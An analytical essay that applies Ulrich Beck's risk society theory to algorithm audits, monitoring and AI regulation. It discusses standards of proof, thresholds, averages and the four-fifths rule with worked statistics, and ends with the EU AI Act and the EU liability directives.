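# Ulrich Beck's risk society and the growth of algorithmic auditing, monitoring and assessment

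## What Beck meant by a risk society, and what it means to hold an institution to account

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) argued that modern society had become a risk society, one "increasingly occupied with debating, preventing and managing risks that it itself has produced". That definition comes from *Living in the world risk society* (2006), a lecture he gave at the London School of Economics. Beck held chairs at Münster, Bamberg and, from 1992, Munich. He introduced the term in *Risikogesellschaft* (1986), which has been translated into more than 25 languages, according to *Personal Data*, LMU Munich's page about him. In their introduction to the English edition, *Risk Society* (1992), Scott Lash and Brian Wynne estimated that the German original sold about 60,000 copies in its first five years. Few post-war works of social science other than textbooks had sold as well.

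*Risikogesellschaft* (2020), an essay by Werner Glenewinkel and Erhard Treutner from HSPV NRW, a German college of police and public administration, recounts that Beck had finished his manuscript only weeks before the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 and then added a second preface. In it he wrote that every earlier disaster had left some people on the safe side of a border, free to think of the victims as "others", but that nuclear fallout had ended this separation. He also remarked that readers could now take his theory for a plain description of the present. In later books he extended it to terrorism, climate change and the financial crisis, and in 2011 he sat on the German government's ethics commission on nuclear energy.

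Beck did not claim to have proved any of this. In the original preface to *Risk Society*, he disowned empirical social research and described what followed as projective theory "without any methodological safeguards". That is a reason to treat his claims as hypotheses and test them on one kind of institution at a time. The institutions of interest here audit algorithms, monitor people with software, or assess advanced AI systems. Beck mostly had reactors and chemicals in mind. He wrote little about digital monitoring and nothing about algorithm audits, so applying his theory to them extends it. The extension is worth trying because both his cases and these raise the question of when checking makes a powerful organization answer for what it does, and when it shields the organization from having to answer.

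### From sharing out wealth to sharing out dangers

Beck argued that while people are short of food and housing, a society's main conflict is over who gets what, and most people tolerate smoke and dirty rivers if the industry that causes them also relieves the shortage. *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of the 1986 book, describes how industry's success weakens this tolerance. Rising productivity and the welfare state reduce acute need, at least in rich countries, where for many people overweight has replaced hunger as the problem. The same productive power multiplies hazards, and more people learn about them. People who no longer worry about having enough bread start to ask why they should accept pesticide residue in it. Conflict over who bears the dangers then joins the older conflict over who gets the goods. Beck thought West Germany had reached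 this point by the early 1970s at the latest, but he said that the two conflicts overlap and that his country was not yet a risk society.

People try to acquire wealth, but they try to avoid hazards, deny them, or persuade everyone that they are something else. Poorer people still get more than their share of many hazards, but some also harm the people who profit from them, as when factory owners breathe polluted air. Beck called this the boomerang effect. He also noticed that hazards are good business, because the demand for protection, unlike hunger, has no natural limit.

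People also cannot detect some hazards on their own. In the early nineteenth century, anyone could smell that the Thames was foul, and sailors who fell in reportedly choked on the fumes before they could drown. Radioactivity and traces of pesticide have no smell, and detecting them takes theories, experiments and instruments. People therefore depend on experts to tell them whether they have been exposed, and those experts often work for or advise the organizations that produced the hazard.

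Beck said this changes institutions "from trustee to suspect". People had relied on science, business and government to keep them safe. They still do, because they have no alternative, but they now also see these institutions as a source of danger. Lash and Wynne described how this affected sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after rain washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto their hills. The contamination lasted far longer than scientists had predicted, and many farmers began to ask whether some of it was older and had come from Sellafield, the nuclear site nearby. Scientists assured them that they could tell the two sources apart, but the farmers had no way to check. Interviews found that the farmers' distrust was mixed with a reluctance to voice their suspicion, even when they could give good reasons for it, because many farming families had sons, daughters or friends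 working at Sellafield and some farmers worked there part-time.

### Risks that people make

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens supplied the most usable name for the dangers Beck was writing about, "manufactured risk". *Risk and Responsibility* (Giddens, 1999) distinguishes it from external risk, which strikes individuals unexpectedly but strikes a whole population regularly enough for actuaries to tabulate. The post-war welfare state understood sickness and unemployment as external risks. A manufactured risk arises from human decisions and technology, and there is often little past experience from which to calculate it. Giddens's example was the aftermath of Chernobyl, where nobody knew whether the fallout had affected hundreds of people or millions. According to Lash and Wynne, Giddens and Beck had reached similar positions largely independently, Giddens from abstract social theory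 and Beck from the sociology of institutions.

Beck's preferred term was "manufactured uncertainties". In *World Risk Society and Manufactured Uncertainties* he distinguished these from two older kinds of trouble: threats that people attribute to God or nature, and calculable risks that insurance and compensation can cover. These categories overlap. In *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner and colleagues, 2011), the historian Uwe Lübken pointed out that people have engineered many of the forests that burn and have built on many of the plains that flood. The geographer Gilbert White had observed in 1945 that God may send the flood but people are largely responsible for the losses. So it seems better to treat "manufactured" as a matter of degree. Accountability depends on whether someone made a decision that raised the danger, because others can ask about that decision. Nobody is accountable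 for an earthquake, but a planning authority can be called to a hearing to explain why it allowed houses on a fault line.

Reflexive modernization is Beck's name for the process in which the side effects of modernization undermine the institutions that produced them. Beck mainly used "reflexive" to mean self-confrontation, which can happen without anyone reflecting. For example, a chemical industry raises harvests, the residues turn up in mothers' milk, and the authority that licensed the chemicals loses the trust on which its licences depend. Many readers take the word to mean thoughtful, and some of Beck's allies did lean that way. Giddens wrote of coming to terms with the limits of the modern order, and Lash and Wynne hoped for a learning process. Beck insisted that reflexive modernization was a consequence of modernity's success and did not require a breakdown. Better science does not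 stop it either, since even the best science keeps producing alternative risks, as he told Culver and colleagues in Munich in 2010.

### Catastrophes that have not happened

For Beck, a risk is the anticipation of a catastrophe. Once the catastrophe happens, the risk lies in the next one, such as another attack or leak. He was already using this idea in the opening chapter of his 1986 book, where he took an example from a report by West Germany's council of environmental experts. Nitrogen fertilizer was putting nitrates into the soil, and the subsoil was breaking most of them down before they reached the deep groundwater that supplied drinking water. Nobody knew exactly how this happened or how long it would continue. The council feared that nitrates might reach the deeper layers years or decades later, which was a reason to act even though the deep water had not yet suffered significant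 damage.

It is hard to hold anyone responsible for a risk, because the evidence that would settle the argument lies in the future. Until then, a risk exists publicly only to the extent that somebody measures it, models it or puts it on television. Beck concluded that defining risks is a form of power, and he called the rules and resources that determine who has that power "relations of definition".

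In the 2006 lecture, Beck listed three features of the new global risks. One of them, de-localization, means that causes and effects do not stay in one place. For example, a reactor in Soviet Ukraine contaminated farmers' sheep in the Cumbrian hills of England. Beck also applied the term to time, because nuclear waste stays dangerous for longer than anyone can reliably plan. He applied it as well to chains of cause and effect, such as those in financial crises, that are so long that nobody can say with confidence who did what.

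Incalculability means that nobody can reliably quantify the consequences, partly because scientists keep discovering gaps in their knowledge that they had been unaware of. Beck's example was CFCs, a family of coolants discovered some forty-five years before the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed, in 1974, that they destroy the ozone layer. No early risk assessment could have given that outcome any probability, because nobody had thought of it. (Beck conflates ozone loss with global warming, which is a separate problem, but his point about unforeseen outcomes stands.) He drew on the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that for some questions, such as the price of copper in twenty years' time, there is no scientific basis for any probability.

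The last feature is non-compensability. Industrial societies tolerated accidents on the understanding that someone would pay for the damage. If the sea permanently covers a small island state, money can rehouse the islanders but cannot give them their country back. Beck adopted the French theorist François Ewald's conclusion that precaution replaces compensation where compensation fails, and governments begin to act against dangers that nobody has proved exist.

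### Promising control where knowledge is weakest

Beck thought that institutions promise more as they know less, and he called this the irony of risk. In his account, citizens believe they have a right to safety and hold politicians to it. When a danger is uncertain, a politician who does nothing and turns out wrong fares much worse than one who overreacts. So the politician declares the situation under control, most firmly where doubt is greatest, because that is where the public most wants to hear it. Beck recalled ministers who jumped into rivers or had their children eat hamburgers to prove that everything was safe. After such a performance, people see every accident as a broken promise, which increases the distrust the performance was meant to reduce.

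Experience can mislead institutions by directing their attention to dangers they already know how to calculate. Beck's example was the United States, which was spending billions of dollars on missile defence when terrorists turned passenger aircraft into weapons. He did not think refusing to act on uncertain threats was safer, since a decision to do nothing also rests on ignorance.

Giddens described the same trap from the side of those who give the warnings. People accuse officials of scaremongering if they publicize a danger that turns out to be small, and of a cover-up if they play down one that turns out to be large, as the British government did with BSE ("mad cow disease"). Nobody can know beforehand how large the danger will be. Even a warning that keeps an epidemic small by changing people's behaviour looks like scaremongering afterwards. Beck and Giddens both argued from well-chosen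 episodes, and neither counted how often institutions respond to ignorance with modesty. Some surely do, so the irony is best treated as a tendency to look for in a given case.

One objection is that life in rich countries has never been so safe. Mythen notes in *Ulrich Beck*, a critical introduction to the theory, that infectious and epidemic disease has fallen dramatically over the past 150 years, and that commentators of quite different persuasions credit expert knowledge about risk with removing many threats to public health. A British colleague once told Beck at a conference that the risk society had a German taste, a taste of security and wealth, and that Britain could not afford to be one. The BSE crisis broke out in Britain a couple of months later. Beck's answer to the objection was that anticipating disaster compels people to act, however safe they objectively are by historical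 standards. Giddens agreed that a risk society is more preoccupied with safety and the future than its predecessors, but not necessarily more dangerous.

The reply works, though it establishes less than Beck wanted. It explains why people in safe countries organize so much of their politics around danger, but it offers no way to tell a warranted alarm from a panic. Beck conceded in the same lecture that the boundary between rationality and hysteria becomes blurred. The reply also does not support his stronger claim of 1986, that modernization has unleashed hazards on a scale previously unknown, because that claim depends heavily on the objective level of danger.

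Beck's claim that the risk society is new is also doubtful. Lawrence Culver, another historian in Culver and colleagues, argued that the Cold War fits Beck's description better than climate change does. Nuclear war threatened everybody, and governments staged the threat with school drills and evacuation plans, whereas climate change will hurt poor and low-lying countries far more than Bavaria. He concluded that if people today live in a risk society, earlier generations did too. This seems right, but it does little to weaken the theory's account of checking. An institution that faces an anticipated disaster has to show that it is in control, whether or not it is, and commissioning a check is one way to do so. This holds even if earlier institutions had to do the same.

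### What it takes to hold an institution to account

Audits, monitoring and automated assessment are forms of checking that people easily confuse. In an audit, a party that presents itself as independent checks something against stated criteria and reports an opinion, as when an accountant signs off a company's books. Monitoring is continuous or repeated observation of people, organizations or machines to detect deviations, as when an employer's software logs how long each warehouse worker pauses between parcels. Automated assessment uses software to score, rank or classify a person, an organization or another computer system. One example is a program that ranks job applicants, which may itself be audited.

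Accountability is something else again: a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. The definition comes, lightly adapted, from Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wanted a way to establish whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable at all, and he found the word in such loose use that he compared it to a dustbin filled with good intentions. He traced its roots to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required the property holders of his realm to render a count of what they possessed, which royal agents listed in the Domesday Books. The direction has since reversed, and citizens now expect the authorities to render the account. (Not everywhere, one might add. The employer who logs the pauses of warehouse staff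 is still counting in William's direction.)

Bovens broke the relation into seven elements and described giving an account as a sequence in which the actor informs the forum, the forum debates and then judges, and consequences may follow. For practical use, his scheme can be reduced to four questions to ask about any audit, monitoring programme or assessment. The wording is not his. His own four questions are to whom the account is given, who gives it, what it is about and why the actor feels obliged to give it.

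1. Is there information? The actor has to disclose what it did and why, under some obligation, and cannot simply choose what to publish.
2. Can someone question it? A forum has to be able to press for more, and to dispute whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate.
3. Can someone judge? Somebody has to be in a position to say that the conduct was acceptable or that it was not.
4. Do consequences follow? They may be fines or dismissal, a veto, or the loss of a public reputation.

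The first question is the easiest to satisfy, and many schemes stop there. Bovens insisted that transparency alone is not accountability, because a published document may never come before any particular forum. For the fourth question, he required only that consequences be possible. In his view, this possibility separates being held to account from providing information without commitment. Asking whether consequences actually follow is a harder test and a useful addition, because institutions may stop fearing a power that is never used.

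Bovens counted informal consequences as well as formal penalties. Ombudsmen in many countries get results even though they cannot impose a formal penalty. Audit offices can expose waste but usually have to rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister. School inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands publish their reports online. Bovens found little evidence that many parents act on the detailed ones, but head teachers increasingly feel obliged to account for themselves in public. Someone who looked only for fines would miss these effects, and reading the published reports is not enough to tell whether they had any.

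The "someone" in the second and third questions has to be specified in each case. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, borrowed an illustration from the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, who found the World Bank remarkably accountable to the governments that authorize it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders and critics can therefore both be right and still disagree for years, because they have different groups in mind. The same could easily happen with a company that sells scoring software if it explains everything to the employers who buy the product and nothing to the applicants it scores.

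Bovens defined accountability as actors explaining their conduct after the fact. This is difficult to apply to Beck's risks, because the harm lies in the future and, in the worst cases, its aftermath may be intolerable. Bovens offered part of an answer when he noted that actors who expect a hostile judgement adjust their conduct in advance, and that a parliament can make ministers justify their position before they leave for a negotiation. A forum can also usually examine a decision that has already been made, such as a licence or a declaration that a product is safe, before any disaster happens.

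All of this can be in place and still achieve little. Lash and Wynne describe British farm workers who reported that herbicides were damaging their health. The government referred the matter to its Pesticides Advisory Committee, made up largely of toxicologists, who read the laboratory literature and found no risk. The workers returned with a thicker dossier of medical cases, which the committee dismissed as anecdotal. When public objections forced another review, the committee again found no danger, but added that this held as long as manufacturers made the herbicide, and workers used it, under the correct conditions. The workers knew that, in practice, labels were illegible or lost, the proper sprayers were often unavailable, protective clothing was poor, and crews under pressure sprayed whatever the weather.

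There was information in this case, and the workers questioned it more than once. But the committee judged objections to its own finding, and Lash and Wynne report no consequence for anyone. Lechterman argues that accountability can verify whether conduct meets an agreed standard, but cannot determine which standard to adopt. The farm workers and the committee had no agreed standard for evidence of harm. The committee accepted toxicology papers but not a dossier of sick people.

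## How institutions decide that a harm counts: proof, thresholds and averages

The Pesticides Advisory Committee did not have to invent a reason for turning the farm workers away, because it worked under settled rules about who may testify to a danger and in what form. Such rules are part of what Beck called relations of definition. Beck, in *World at Risk*, a lecture he gave in Seoul in 2008, restated four groups of questions from his book *World Risk Society* (1999) that help to find them:

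1. Who determines how hazardous a product is? Does responsibility lie with the people who produce the risk, with those who benefit from it, or with those who may suffer from it?
2. What do people know, and not know, about the causes and extent of the danger? Who lays down when a cause and an effect count as connected, and who has a right to get which information from whom?
3. What counts as proof when all knowledge is contested and none of it is better than probable?
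4. Who decides on compensation, and how far do the people worst affected take part in writing the rules?

In the farm workers' case, the same toxicologists decided whether there was a danger, what would count as evidence of it, and whether anyone had produced that evidence.

Beck compared relations of definition to Karl Marx's relations of production, and called both relations of domination. For Marx, the main fact about capitalist society was that some people own the factories and the rest have to work in them on the owners' terms. In a risk society, on Beck's analogy, some people control the means of establishing what is dangerous, and the rest have to live with their findings. In his 2006 lecture, Beck added that powerful actors use this control to maximize risks for others and minimize them for themselves.

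The analogy is useful but loose. Ordinary people can't build a steelworks, but they can collect some evidence about what is happening to them, and Beck described parents who did. A factory also has a legal owner, whereas scientists, judges, journalists and civil servants share the power to define a risk and often disagree. The analogy fits better in automated hiring, a field to which Beck never applied it. When an employer buys software to screen job applicants, the vendor and the employer between them design the test, keep the records of everyone they rejected, and often choose the measure of fairness, while a rejected applicant has only the rejection email.

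### Proving the cause

Pseudo-croup is a swelling of the airways that makes small children cough and struggle to breathe at night. By April 1985, as Beck recounts in *Risk Society*, parents of children with the condition had formed more than 100 citizens' groups across West Germany to demand less sulphur dioxide in the air. They soon learned that experts would dismiss what they had seen at the bedside because the link between the pollution and the illness was unproven. It was indeed unproven, because the air in an industrial region mixes smoke from many chimneys, children cough for many reasons, and no parent could show that one company's smoke had made one child ill. But under the polluter-pays principle, a victim has to identify the polluter before anybody pays. In *Retorno a la teoría de la «sociedad del riesgo»*, a Spanish version of part of *World Risk Society*, Beck (2000) argues more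 generally that this principle loses its force with the new dangers because it is hardly possible to attribute the damage to a definite culprit.

Beck thought that strict standards of proof were good scientific practice but had a harmful side effect. A researcher who announces a link that turns out not to exist damages his reputation, whereas if he misses one that does exist, other people may get liver damage or cancer. Beck remarked that a mistake could even earn the researcher a promotion if it suited the right people. Researchers therefore set a high standard of proof. When a ministry adopts the same standard for deciding whether to act, it permits whatever has not been proven harmful. The higher the standard, the fewer risks the ministry recognizes and the more unrecognized ones build up. Failing to recognize a risk does not reduce it. Beck noted that death rates rose significantly once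 sulphur dioxide passed 300 micrograms per cubic metre, whether or not anyone could trace a particular death to a particular chimney.

In a series of pollution trials, Japanese judges had instead accepted a statistical correlation between pollution levels and certain diseases as proof of causation, and had ordered companies to pay enormous damages. In the best-known air pollution case, in 1972, a court held six companies in the port of Yokkaichi jointly liable for lung disease among nearby residents, without requiring the patients to trace the smoke to a particular plant.

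This rule can also go wrong. A town with a chemical works may have more smokers and worse housing than its neighbours, so the company may end up paying for illnesses it did not cause. In *Risk Society*, Beck wrote as if only the strict standard harmed anyone. Later, in *Retorno*, he still rejected waiting for certainty, but he also warned that if people treat missing knowledge as a reason to act, everything becomes risky and the alarm leaves them feeling powerless.

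It seems best to think of a standard of proof as a way of dividing the burden of mistakes between those who cause harm and those who suffer it, since every standard produces some mistakes. The Japanese judges shifted part of that burden from the patients to the companies, and did so in open court, where others could challenge their reasoning. Their solution still depended on someone having measured the pollution and counted the sick, because victims cannot show a correlation without those figures.

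### Limits that work as permits

Most pollution never reaches a court because the factory has kept within an official limit. An acceptable level, in Beck's sense, is an official limit below which an exposure or a disparity counts as harmless. He pointed out that anyone who sets such a limit also consents to everything below it. Investigators had found that children suffered pseudo-croup surprisingly often at short-term sulphur dioxide levels of 200 micrograms per cubic metre. West Germany permitted 400, four times what the World Health Organization considered acceptable, so levels linked to illness in children officially counted as harmless.

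The substances a limit omits may matter more than those it covers. West Germany's decree on maximum amounts of chemicals in food omitted whole families of poisons because the law did not class them as pesticides. Companies could use and sell a new compound without restriction, though nobody had declared it safe, for the three or four years that an appraisal usually took, if there was an appraisal at all. Beck cited a warning from the American Council on Environmental Quality that more than four million chemical compounds existed and that very little was known about their possible effects on health.

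Limits for single substances also ignore that people take in many substances at once. Beck imagined a gang of poisoners who stand before their victim and assure the judge that each of them stayed well under the limit. The limits also don't account for how substances may interact, as medicines do when one drug cancels or multiplies the effect of another.

Regulators estimate exposure limits for people from animal tests, but species can differ widely in sensitivity. Beck's example was TCDD, the dioxin that escaped from a chemical plant at Seveso in Italy. Guinea pigs are ten to twenty times as sensitive to it as mice, and three to five thousand times as sensitive as hamsters, but these comparisons do not show how sensitive people are. Regulators allow for their ignorance by applying a safety factor, a margin between the dose that animals tolerate and the dose they permit for people. Beck compared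 this to filling in a lottery ticket and waiting. Only exposing people can show what a substance does to them, and people are then exposed through food, air and water, but nobody keeps records as the laboratory did for the guinea pigs. People have to notice their own symptoms and prove what caused them. The company's compliance with the limit is then used as evidence against them, even though regulators had to estimate that limit because they lacked evidence about people.

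Campbell and Currie's *Against Beck* (2006) rejects nearly all of this. It argues that Beck's criticisms of risk analysis are groundless, that he distorts how analysts use probability, and that his objections to allowing acceptable levels of toxic chemicals fail. The paper is surely right about acceptable levels. Beck suggested that limits would be unnecessary if people could agree not to poison one another at all. But arsenic occurs naturally in groundwater, and the chlorine that keeps cholera out of tap water is itself toxic in large amounts, so a limit of zero is often impossible or harmful and somebody has to choose another number. This objection does not answer Beck's complaints about sums, omissions and missing records, because they concern what people take the number to prove once they have it.

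### What an average hides

West Germany's council of environmental experts reported in 1985 that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average", then added that dangerous concentrations sometimes occurred in children, though only near industrial plants. Beck compared this use of averages to saying that two men have eaten one apple each when one man has eaten both. He noticed that the experts had sorted people by region and age, which are categories a biologist would think of, and not by income, work or diet. The average alone doesn't show whether some group lives in conditions where a level that is harmless on average is deadly.

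The pseudo-croup parents found the same trick in the air measurements. Officials averaged the peaks from heavily polluted districts with readings from leafy residential ones, and the result came out within the limit. Suppose that one district measures 500 micrograms and three wooded suburbs measure 100 each. The average is 200, half the legal limit, and the children in the first district are breathing 500. As the parents put it, their children were "not getting sick from the average value". (Australia's Robodebt scheme later did with time what these officials had done with space, by spreading people's yearly income evenly over fortnights to calculate their welfare debts.)

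The parents discovered this by collecting data and learning to read it. Beck called them "small, private alternative experts". But he also saw that people who have lost faith in the experts have to use the experts' methods to be heard, because a risk does not exist for lawyers, doctors or insurers until science recognizes it. To use those methods, people need access to the measurements, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much can depend on that access.

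### The same gap, proved and unproved

If an employer's software selects 60% of applicants in one group and 50% in another, an analyst can test this gap in two common ways.

One is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted guidelines containing the "four-fifths rule", under which they would generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. This employer's ratio is 50 divided by 60, or 0.83, so it passes.

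The other is a test of statistical significance. It asks how often a gap this large would turn up by luck if the software treated both groups alike. The analyst divides the gap by the amount of variation that luck would typically produce, and calls the result z. With 100 people in each group, and 55% of everyone selected, the sum is

z = (0.60 − 0.50) / √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.10 / 0.070 ≈ 1.4

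Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. By convention, a gap is significant only if that figure is below 5%, which means a z of at least 1.96, so this gap is not significant. With 1,000 people in each group, the variation due to luck shrinks to 0.022 and the same gap has a z of about 4.5. Luck alone would then produce a gap at least this large fewer than ten times in a million.

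| People in each group | Selected | z | Significant? | Impact ratio | Passes four-fifths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 and 50 | 1.4 | No | 0.83 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 600 and 500 | 4.5 | Yes | 0.83 | Yes |
| 100 | 60 and 47 | 1.8 | No | 0.78 | No |

The software is the same in the first two rows, and only the amount of data differs. If rejected applicants find one another through a union and compile records on 100 people from each group, an expert witness will have to concede that their figures are consistent with chance. In this example, they would need about 190 people in each group for the gap to count as significant. The company, with records on 1,000 people from each group on its server, can see that the gap is significant, and it can keep this hidden without lying, by declining to share the records. Whoever holds the full data therefore decides what others can prove.

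The company could also divide the data. If ten branches each test their own 100 and 100, and each finds the same gap, every branch can report that it found nothing significant. Pooling the measurements hid the harm from the parents, but here it is the only way to see the harm. Since pooling can either hide or reveal a harm, it is more useful to ask who chose the unit of measurement and whether anybody else can try a different one.

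Neither test makes a good pass mark by itself. With 100,000 people in each group, a gap of half a percentage point is statistically significant, though it may hardly matter to anyone. The impact ratio compares only selection rates, so it can miss large differences in rejection rates. If software clears 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, well above the 0.80 threshold, but people in the second group are five times as likely to be turned away. The agencies that wrote the 1978 guidelines knew that the tests could disagree. They allowed that a ratio above 0.80 might still amount to adverse impact if the gap was significant in both statistical and practical terms, and that a ratio below 0.80 might not if the numbers were small. People who quote 0.80 as a pass mark tend to omit these exceptions.

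### Five tools that pass

Beck's example of the gang of poisoners also applies to hiring, where each screening tool can pass a test that the whole process fails. Suppose that applicants go through five tools in turn, perhaps a CV filter, a questionnaire, a game, a recorded interview and a final ranking. At each stage, 80% of the remaining applicants from one group get through, compared with 68% from the other. Each tool therefore has an impact ratio of 0.85 and passes the four-fifths rule. If 1,000 people from each group apply, 328 of the first group reach the end and 145 of the second. Because the ratios multiply, the overall ratio falls to 0.72 after two tools, which already fails the rule, and to 0.44 after all five.

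Multiplying the ratios gives the exact overall ratio when each tool's ratio describes the people who reached that stage. If each vendor tests its tool on a fresh pool of applicants, the overall ratio may differ from the product. Tools that all reject the same people add little to one another's effect, and in the extreme case the overall ratio stays at 0.85. Five separate reports are not enough to determine which case applies.

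The 1978 guidelines address this by starting from the total selection process and examining the individual steps if the total shows a problem. That works when one employer holds the records for every stage and somebody asks for them. It works less well when the check applies to a single product, as in New York City's hiring audit law, which requires an audit of each automated tool. As with chemicals, every supplier can be within the limit while the applicant is exposed to the combined effect.

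### Why regulators set thresholds anyway

Accountability needs an agreed standard for judging conduct, and a threshold is often the only standard precise enough to enforce. A factory inspector needs to know what meter reading is a violation, and the factory's manager needs to know it beforehand to decide which filter to buy. Without a number, each case depends on the inspector's judgement, and the company with the best lawyers will usually get the most lenient treatment. These are reasons not to dismiss thresholds as a fraud, as Beck sometimes seemed to do.

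Thresholds help critics too. The parents of children with pseudo-croup could say that West Germany allowed four times as much air pollution as the World Health Organization did. If the law had only required companies to keep the air "reasonably clean", the parents would have had no German limit to compare with the WHO's.

Risk-based regulators sort activities by risk, concentrate on the riskiest and leave the rest largely alone. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) explains that this approach became popular in Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers thought that industry was over-regulated, and that it appeals to regulators who have less time and money than their job requires. Fry draws on the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, who argue that any such regulator has to decide who is at risk and how much risk is tolerable. Regulators make these decisions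 even when they do not acknowledge them, but a published threshold at least lets outsiders see what they decided.

A threshold can serve as a trigger or as a certificate. When it is a trigger, someone must explain a result that fails, and a result that passes settles nothing for good. The four-fifths rule started out roughly this way. When it is a certificate, a vendor has every reason to adjust a tool until it scores 0.81 and then stop. Beck's criticisms apply fully to thresholds used as certificates and much less to those used as triggers.

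### Sorting rights by risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates artificial intelligence by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" ones. Some other systems face lighter transparency rules, and most of the rest are unregulated. Legislators have taken a similar approach to food. Fry describes how European meat inspection measures the risk to public health by the presence of bacteria such as *Salmonella*. But the AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and no laboratory test can detect harm to those rights.

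When judges decide whether someone has violated a right, they generally ask whether the interference served a legitimate aim and went no further than necessary. They weigh competing claims in a particular case, which does not produce a number that an official could compare with a limit. So the legislators listed areas in the EU's AI Act instead, including education, hiring, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. Each entry is sensible, but politicians negotiated the list, and no calculation would have produced it. The European Commission may add new uses in these areas if they pose a risk "equivalent to or greater than" that of the uses already listed. The Act names factors for the Commission to consider, but provides no scale for comparing a wrongly refused school place with a wrongly refused loan.

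Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail, but the bodies that write them have far more experience with the safety of machines than with rights. Beck saw something similar in the chemicals decree. The German word for a limit, *Grenzwert*, contains the word for value, *Wert*, and he remarked that values had once been a matter for ethics, not chemistry. A committee that decides how much error is tolerable in a hiring tool is making an ethical choice, and outsiders may find it hard to notice that a choice was made.

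Kusche (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and/as Risk*, examined attempts to turn values into measurements. Computer scientists have proposed many ways to quantify fairness, and she observes that the more technical proposals do not address the huge distance between fairness as a principle and the number they compute. The impact ratio is one such number. Other proposals are more modest and would use their figures only as evidence for a court to weigh. The most ambitious attempt she discusses came in 2020 from the AI Ethics Impact Group, led by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and the engineering association VDE. The group proposed to break each value down into criteria, the criteria into indicators and the indicators into observable things, and to publish the result as a product label. It acknowledged that nobody can deduce the criteria from a value. People have to argue for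 them, and the group did not specify which people, beyond suggesting a scientifically and technically informed setting.

Kusche also cites a review of AI ethics guidelines. According to the review, the guidelines include privacy, accountability and fairness, and engineers have tools for some versions of these values. Sustainability and the integrity of democratic politics are conspicuously absent, possibly because nobody has a technical fix for them. Beck made a similar complaint about the chemicals decree, which left poisons off its list.

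The AI Act avoids one of the faults Beck found in acceptable levels, because it does not treat compliance as legal proof that a system is harmless. National authorities can act against a high-risk system that complies with all the rules but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They may not have the information to use this power, however, since much of what they know will come from the companies.

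### Deciding without knowing

All these schemes assume that somebody can judge in advance what a system might do. Fry objects that some AI technologies do not present risks in this sense, because nobody can calculate how likely or how bad the undesirable outcomes are. White and Lidskog (2021) develop this objection in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, where they treat ignorance as a regular part of every decision about AI, which regulators should plan for and which more research will not remove.

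They describe three limits on what anyone can know. First, developers cannot learn everything about a system before releasing it, partly because testing takes time and money and partly because trained neural networks are hard to understand. One student's program for picking out photographs of animals turned out to be responding to blurred backgrounds, since photographers blur the background when they focus on an animal. Second, new knowledge raises new questions, so known ignorance tends to grow along with knowledge. Third, some surprises involve things researchers have not thought to ask about, as the effect of CFCs on the ozone layer once did. Tools for looking inside neural networks have improved since 2021, which eases the first limit, but the other two would remain even if every network were transparent.

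White and Lidskog also show that some harms are easier to count than others, using the researcher Kate Crawford's distinction between harms of allocation and harms of representation. Harms of allocation occur when a system denies somebody a job or a loan. They are immediate and fairly easy to quantify, and an impact ratio can measure only this kind of harm. Harms of representation concern how a system portrays people, as when Google's photo software labelled a black couple as gorillas in 2015. An engineer can delete the label, but that does not address what it means to call a black person a gorilla, or the history behind the insult.

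Because some failures will remain unknown until they happen, White and Lidskog recommend that those who deploy a system arrange its surroundings to contain the damage. They also call for research on how systems fail in real use, and in some cases they would ask whether the system should be built at all. Their example is predictive policing, because they read social science as contradicting the kind of policing it supports, however fair the software. This advice is sensible but rather general. They ask everyone involved to be modest, but that does not help a judge decide who should pay when containment fails. Even if nobody could have foreseen the failure, somebody has to bear the loss, and the rules of proof largely determine who.

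### Moving the burden of proof

The European Union has changed some of those rules with its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces one from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but she still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

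Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets must be protected. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. In the worked example of the 100 and the 1,000, this means that the party holding the full data can no longer win simply by withholding it.

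The law also helps claimants through further presumptions, all of which the company may rebut. The court must presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult for a claimant, even after disclosure, she has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. These rules move some way towards what the Japanese judges did. Legislators have accepted that a victim may be unable to explain how a machine works because the machine is complex rather than because her claim is weak.

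The directive would not have helped the parents of the coughing children, because the sulphur dioxide was not a product that anyone had sold them. It also will not help most people whom a screening tool rejects. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Its preamble states that discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves give rise to liability under it.

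A second law, the AI Liability Directive, was supposed to fill part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to what the system did. The Commission's example of who would benefit was a person who suffered discrimination in a recruitment process that used AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally did so later that year.

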